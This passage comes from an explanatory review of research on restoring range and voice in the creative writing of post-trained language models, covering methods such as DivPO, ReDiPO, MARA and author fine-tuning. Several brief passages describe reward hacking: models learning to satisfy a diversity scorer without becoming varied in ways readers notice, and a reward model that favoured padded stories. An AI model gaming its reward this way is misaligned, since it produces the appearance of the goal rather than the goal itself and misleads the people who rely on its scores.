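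In practice the result is only approximate, because programs mix the models token by token and rescale at every step. The reference model is usually the one that SFT produced, and Olmo 3 had already lost most of its range by that stage. Mixing in the original base model instead could restore the range that SFT removed, and perhaps some of the human voices the base model learned. It would also bring back some of the base model's incoherence and its tendency to ignore requests. The user has to run both models at once and have access to their probabilities, so the method won't work for models whose developers keep the base version private.

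### Whether lost range can come back

After suppressing their models' written reasoning, Karouzos and colleagues concluded that "the cost is paid at training time". But testing one change at inference can't show that no such change would help, and the experiments with prompts show that some do.

The closest test followed the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through post-training. The base model's poem continuations scored 45.4 per cent for diversity, measured by embedding distance. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30 per cent throughout, so after DPO the model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity instead of a quarter. Zhang and colleagues infer that post-trained models retain much of their range but don't show it with ordinary prompts. The results support this inference, at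 least for DPO.

It is less clear whether these prompts recover the same range the base model had. Some of the base model's variety consists of failed attempts, which are not worth recovering. The prompts also vary the features that a model or researcher thought to list, such as setting, tone and narrator, so they don't recover a style that nobody lists and to which the tuned model gives almost no probability. The model's answers to ordinary requests remain as narrow as before, so only people who know these methods benefit.

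The claim that lost range can't be restored is therefore wrong for ideas and untested for voice. One way to test it for voice would be to run a classifier like the one in *StoryScope* on stories from Gacha Decoding or from prompts with sample passages. If the classifier still identified the right model almost every time, these methods would be producing new plots without hiding the model's own style.

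## Changing how the model is trained

A developer who wants better prose from a model might want more range, so that fifty requests for a story produce fifty different stories, or a distinctive voice that all fifty share. These aims can conflict, because training that rewards responses for differing in every respect, including tone and sentence length, penalises the consistency that makes a voice recognisable. Most research on training aims to increase range.

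### Rare responses as winners

In ordinary DPO, a developer often samples many responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and trains the model towards the best one and away from the worst. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed only how this pair is chosen. DivPO trains the model towards the rarest of the high-scoring responses and away from the most common of the low-scoring ones. A threshold sets how far below the top score a response can fall and still count as high-scoring. At zero, DivPO is the same as DPO, and raising the threshold makes the model's responses more varied but somewhat lowers their quality. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by another language model's rating.

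The researchers first asked for a random person's name, city and occupation 10,000 times. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, called the person Astrid more than a tenth of the time. On average, 24 per cent of its valid answers for each attribute were distinct. Training with DPO on freshly sampled responses lowered that share to 9 per cent, while training with DivPO raised it to 54 per cent. The paper describes this as 45.6 per cent more diversity than DPO, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, and DivPO's share is more than six times DPO's. However, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same single prompt.

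The paper's other headline figure, a 74.6 per cent increase in "story diversity" over DPO, comes from a task in which the model listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. To get full stories, Lanchantin and colleagues gave these lists to the original Llama model, which had not been trained with DivPO. Sixteen stories written from DivPO's lists contained 15 per cent more distinct words than sixteen written from DPO's. So DivPO made the seeds for the stories more varied, much as the dice do in Gacha Decoding, but the experiment didn't test whether a DivPO model writes more varied stories itself.

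### Bringing back the base model's answers

DivPO can only choose among responses that the model still produces. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) introduces ReDiPO, which samples 16 responses to each prompt from the base model as well as 16 from its post-trained version. The post-trained model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style but keeps their subject. Filters then remove unsafe responses and those that follow the request poorly.

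The winner in each pair is the response that is less like its nearest neighbour among all the responses:

$$D(r_i)=1-\max_{j\neq i}\,\text{similarity}(r_i,r_j)$$

Both responses in a pair must score similarly on following the request, so that the comparison mainly teaches the model to prefer the less redundant one. Ordinary DPO then trains the post-trained model on these pairs.

Samuel and colleagues tested the result on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten responses to a prompt are really different.

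| Model | Base | Post-trained | After DivPO | After ReDiPO | Share of the loss regained by ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 | 55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 | 62% |

ReDiPO raised the count by 134, 33 and 44 per cent, while DivPO changed it by 0, −6 and −4 per cent. The 134 per cent gain was Qwen's, and it is so large mostly because Qwen started so low. Qwen regained the smallest share of what post-training had removed. DivPO's failure here is consistent with its earlier success, because this time the training prompts were general and the test prompts came from elsewhere.

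When the researchers picked the pairs at random, OLMo's count rose only to 5.76, so choosing pairs for diversity matters. Skipping the rewriting step gave a count of 6.64. They didn't try leaving out the base model's answers, so we don't know how much those answers contribute.

They also measured what the extra range cost:

| Measure, before and after ReDiPO | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
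|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of conversation (out of 10) | 7.45 → 7.04 | 6.92 → 6.96 | 6.48 → 6.59 |
| Requests with checkable requirements fulfilled | 82% → 81% | 82% → 84% | 74% → 68% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 4.2% → 2.9% | 10.4% → 8.3% | 22.5% → 19.2% |

Llama's score for following checkable instructions fell by six percentage points, a fairly large drop for a method meant to preserve this ability. Harmful responses decreased, though within the margin of error, so there is no sign that bringing back the base model's answers made the models less safe.

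Other methods do more harm to safety and instruction-following. DDPO, which Chung and colleagues published in 2025, learns from human stories and gives more weight to comparisons whose winner differs from the other responses. Qwen gave 6.83 distinct responses after DDPO, compared with 5.88 after ReDiPO training on the same prompts. But 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded after DDPO, compared with 7.5 per cent after ReDiPO, and the model fulfilled only 57 per cent of checkable requests after DDPO, compared with 82 per cent after ReDiPO.

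ReDiPO's rewriting step deliberately puts unusual ideas into the post-trained model's usual style, so the method was never meant to change the model's voice. Samuel and colleagues accept that their findings don't extend to stylistic variety. When they asked for a monster in an underground world, the original Qwen model kept inventing translucent child spirits with names like the Hollow Echo and the Gloomling. After ReDiPO, it produced ten different monsters, including a watcher made of fractured glass. But two of the three the paper quotes are called the Gloom-Spider and the Gloomshard, and the Gloomshard still comes from "the desperate silence of a lost child".

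### Evening out the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed that the usual objective of reinforcement learning often has a narrow optimum, propose a repair called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes a good response *a* that the reference model already finds likely and uses it as an anchor. Any other good response *b* then gets a reward just large enough to make the two equally likely at the optimum. The odds formula for the best model gives the amount:

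$$r'(b)=r(a)+\beta\,\big[\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\big]$$

The reference model gave the three equally funny coffee jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.1 and the most common joke as the anchor, the other two get bonuses of 0.05 and 0.09, and the best model produces each joke a third of the time. MARA thus reverses typicality bias by rewarding responses for being unfamiliar instead of familiar. Where there are no good responses, the target stays close to the reference model.

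GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. It uses the reference model's probabilities as its measure of diversity, so it doesn't need a separate one.

The formula makes all good texts equally likely, which is a weakness for fiction because some kinds of story have many more good wordings than others. If a reconciliation plot has 900 good wordings and a plot about a cat in a concert hall has 100, the model would still write the reconciliation nine times out of ten. Similarly, there are vastly more good texts of 2,000 words than of 200, so the model would almost never write a short one. To avoid these problems, a developer would have to group the texts by kind, or compare only texts of similar length.

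Sinha and colleagues, who trace collapse to the extra practice that common outcomes get, propose inverse probability scaling. Suppose training divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Their equation for how the odds change then becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(r_i-r_j)-(p_i-p_j)\sum_k r_k$$

When two outcomes earn equal rewards, the more common one now becomes less likely relative to the other until they are equally likely. In the earlier example, with good endings at 30 and 20 per cent, the log of their ratio now falls at a rate of 0.2, whereas without scaling it grew at 0.05. But this method requires the probability of each outcome, and for a story someone has to decide which endings count as the same.

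### Separating the plan from the wording

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, change training from the beginning. They treat a response *y* to a request *x* as the result of choosing a plan *z* and then putting it into words:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Ordinary SFT teaches the model how an assistant writes (*Q*), but the model also picks up the narrow choice of subjects in the example data (*R*). Springer and colleagues want post-training to change *Q* but not *R*.

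One method makes the model's plan for a text visible by putting short tags before each passage of the pretraining text, such as "ACTION: departure" or the names of the characters. The model therefore learns to predict plans as varied as the writing on the web. During SFT, the tags go between each request and its example response, but the model isn't penalized for errors in predicting them, so this training should do little to change which plans it produces. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, which the user doesn't see, and then a story to fit them.

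The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and asked each for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight attributes of every story, including genre, location and the main character's name. The table shows the average entropy of the labels.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
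| After training with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

In the largest model, the tags prevented about 85 per cent of the loss. They barely changed its accuracy, which averaged 62.3 per cent across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4 per cent after ordinary SFT. It scored one point higher on school mathematics.

Springer and colleagues also directly tested whether narrow example data narrows a model. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the range of topics in the models' own stories followed the range in the data, but with tags it depended on the data much less. This is good evidence for Karouzos and colleagues' explanation of the early loss in Olmo 3, where the method was the same but the example data differed.

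The method can't easily fix an existing model. When the researchers added tags only during SFT, the one-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. All the models are very small by current standards, and none went through preference tuning, which might narrow the choice of tags again.

The tags describe content, so the wording still comes from post-training. One story in the paper, with a tag that sets it in Baghdad, opens in a place "where time seemed to bend to the rhythm of familiar human emotions". Tags for sentence length or the narrator's manner might also preserve some variety of style, but Springer and colleagues didn't try them.

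### What the scores miss

All these methods need some measure of difference, and the main objection to them is that a model can do well on the measure without becoming more varied in ways that readers notice. The workshop paper *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that openings and emotional arcs stayed narrow even after such training. It tentatively attributes this to implicit preferences in the training data, which training exploits and amplifies.

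The formula for preference tuning shows how that could happen. Suppose a rule picks the winner of each pair of stories for its unusual words, regardless of how it opens. Suppose also that the winner opens with the weather in 55 per cent of the pairs where only one story does, either by chance or because the reward model scores such openings slightly higher. If the model opened half of its stories with the weather before training, then at β = 0.1, the value used for DivPO, the best model under the formula would do so 88 per cent of the time. Its vocabulary could become more varied at the same time.

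Another unintended preference is for short texts. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found that common diversity scores and their own reward model both favoured them. When they applied DivPO to five-sentence stories, the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. They then had the model redraft its stories to avoid repetition, and kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. Models trained on these pairs still produced more diverse text, so a better diversity score doesn't require shorter text.

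Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) ran the clearest test of using a score as a training target, in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. They first trained Llama's base model on 18 million tokens of fiction. To restore its ability to follow requests, they added back 60 per cent of the difference between the post-trained model's weights and the base model's. They then used reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories, with one of two rewards. One rewarded embedding distance. The other, used in a method they call DivLM, rewarded an even spread of genres, tones and styles, along with different names. Stories earned the diversity reward only if they met a minimum standard of quality. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

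| Llama-3.1-8B | Embedding distance | Genre | Tone | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post-trained model | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| After training on fiction | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Then rewarded for embedding distance | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Then rewarded for the named features | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Rewarding embedding distance undid most of the gain in tone and left the stories less varied in style than those of the original model. Rewarding the named features produced nearly the same embedding distance without targeting it, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have thought the two trained models equally varied. For comparison, people's stories for the same prompts had an embedding distance of 0.30.

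Training on fiction accounts for a large part of the improvement, although some of it may come from leaving out 40 per cent of the post-training. The fiction training also made the model unreliable, reducing the share of complete stories from 73 to 11 per cent, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 98 per cent. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos didn't test safety or general accuracy.

The same language model supplied DivLM's rewards and scored the named features, so the last row of the table partly measures how well the trained model learned to get high scores from that scorer. Human ratings are a better check. For each of 30 prompts, three people rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5.

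| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| DDPO | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 2.82 | 4.01 |

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes DQO, which trains for both quality and difference in meaning across a set of responses. DDPO had the greatest embedding distance of the three, but fewer than 2 per cent of its stories were complete. Readers apparently give little credit for variety among stories that don't work.

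*Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticises earlier research for using scores such as embedding distance without saying which properties of a narrative are worth preserving. DivLM's results show that naming these properties helps, but any list will leave some out. DivLM distinguishes three styles (descriptive, action-focused and heavy on dialogue), so a model could divide its stories evenly among them and still end every story with a quiet reconciliation. Developers should therefore test a model on features that were not part of its reward, and have people read several of its stories side by side.

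### Training out the faults

Some training research aims to improve prose rather than increase its range. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties for faults in creative writing. One applies to stories that continue past their natural ending with sentimental epilogues. Another applies to stories that invent an entire social system, such as one based on toothpaste, as an allegory for a single emotional lesson. The penalty for excessive length mentions more focused stories that had received lower scores, which suggests that the reward model had favored padding.

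Penalties like these should make stories less tiresome. But they only discourage particular faults, and the remaining prose may be no more distinctive than before. Removing the clichés and purple prose from the model-written stories in *StoryScope* made them barely any harder to tell from human ones.

### Fine-tuning on one author

The strongest evidence that training can give a model a distinctive voice comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. Both the writers and the models had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The instructions contained 20 sample passages, a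 description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of one of the author's real passages, which the imitation had to follow in content.

In the first condition, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only these instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the passage. They left the test passages out of the training data.

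The judges were the same 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation.

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they are. An odds ratio of 8.16 sounds like a preference of eight to one. But it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and since one is the inverse of the other, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. Its square root is 2.86, which means that readers chose the AI passage 74 per cent of the time. Here are all the results in this form:

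| Share of choices that favoured the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. Pangram's detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. How much an author had published made no clear difference. Training and using a model cost a median of $81 per author.

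Chakrabarty and colleagues say the preference reversed because fine-tuning removed stylistic quirks such as clichés. Their analysis only partly supports this. Among the prompted passages, the more strongly the detector flagged a passage, the less experts liked it, but three measured features of style together accounted for only about a quarter of that effect.

### How far the result goes

The study tests the strong claim that no next-token generator can write distinctive prose. Fine-tuned GPT-4o still predicts one token at a time, and SFT is next-token training. Yet expert readers judged its passages closer to an acclaimed author's style than trained writers' passages were, and somewhat better written. The model won 58 per cent of comparisons against writers from leading programmes, some of whom now have book contracts. That puts it above Cropley's ceiling, which lies between amateur and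 professional work, at least for short passages.

The comparison has limits. The human passages were imitations, and the writers might have done better in their own voices. They also worked from 20 sample passages, while each fine-tuned model was trained on everything its author had published. Each of these models contributed one passage, so the result is based on 30 AI texts. The original authors had already decided what happens in those passages. A novelist has to make those decisions for hundreds of pages, and the study didn't test whether a model can.

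The low detection rate may not mean that the prose is distinctive, because a detector that has learned to recognise the house style of ordinary chatbots may miss a model that has merely lost that style. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It contains real passages by seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and imitations by models trained on their books.

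*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports different figures for the same experiment. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of cases with prompting and the AI passage in 62 per cent after fine-tuning. These percentages are probably higher because they count each pair once, by the majority vote of its three expert judges. If three independent readers each chose the human passage 73.5 per cent of the time, a majority would choose it in about 83 per cent of pairs. The paper also includes interviews with 21 of the writers. After learning which passages they had chosen, many said they no longer trusted themselves to recognise good AI writing.

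Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite as independent corroboration a blind quiz in The New York Times, in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The quiz supports the finding that many people like AI prose when they don't know its source. Whether fine-tuning on one author gives a model that author's voice is a narrower question that needs its own replication.

### Imitation and invention

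Fine-tuning on one author explicitly trains a model to imitate that author, because every departure from the author's habits counts as a mistake. A model that writes like Han Kang is easy to tell from most writers, but not from Han Kang. Adding a second author wouldn't necessarily produce a blend. As with the domestic stories and the ghost stories about cats, an accurate model would write like one author or the other. It might blend them when a request is unlike anything either of them wrote, but nothing in the training rewards it for blending them well.

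Human writers also start by imitating others, so a model's ability to imitate doesn't rule out its developing a voice of its own. An experiment could compare models fine-tuned on single authors, models trained to develop their own voices, and people whose first books came out after the models' training data ends. Each model and person would write 30 passages on the same subjects, with no sample text in the request.

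Readers would study three passages from one source, then choose which of four passages on a new subject came from the same source. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With 100 answers per source, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a score of 40 per cent would be clear evidence of a recognisable voice.

A program that measures style but not subject would then find the nearest match in a large library of published authors. A model trained on Han Kang should be about as close to her books as they are to one another. The first-time authors would show how far a new human voice usually is from its nearest predecessor, and a model with a new voice should be at least that far from its own.

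ChatGPT's house style might well pass both tests, since people recognise it easily and no published author writes quite like it. So expert readers would also have to compare the passages blind with those of the first-time authors and say which writer they would rather keep reading. An imitator should fail only the comparison with the library, and a house style should fail only the comparison by expert readers.

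Training the second group is the hard part, because the reward would have to favour consistency, distance from existing authors and the approval of good readers all at once. A simpler way is for a human editor to pick the most promising passages from a base model, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat until a style settles. If that produced a new voice, it might belong to the editor more than to the model. Having several editors start from copies of the same model would help to separate the two. The more the resulting voices resembled one another, the more of the invention would have come from the model rather than the editors.
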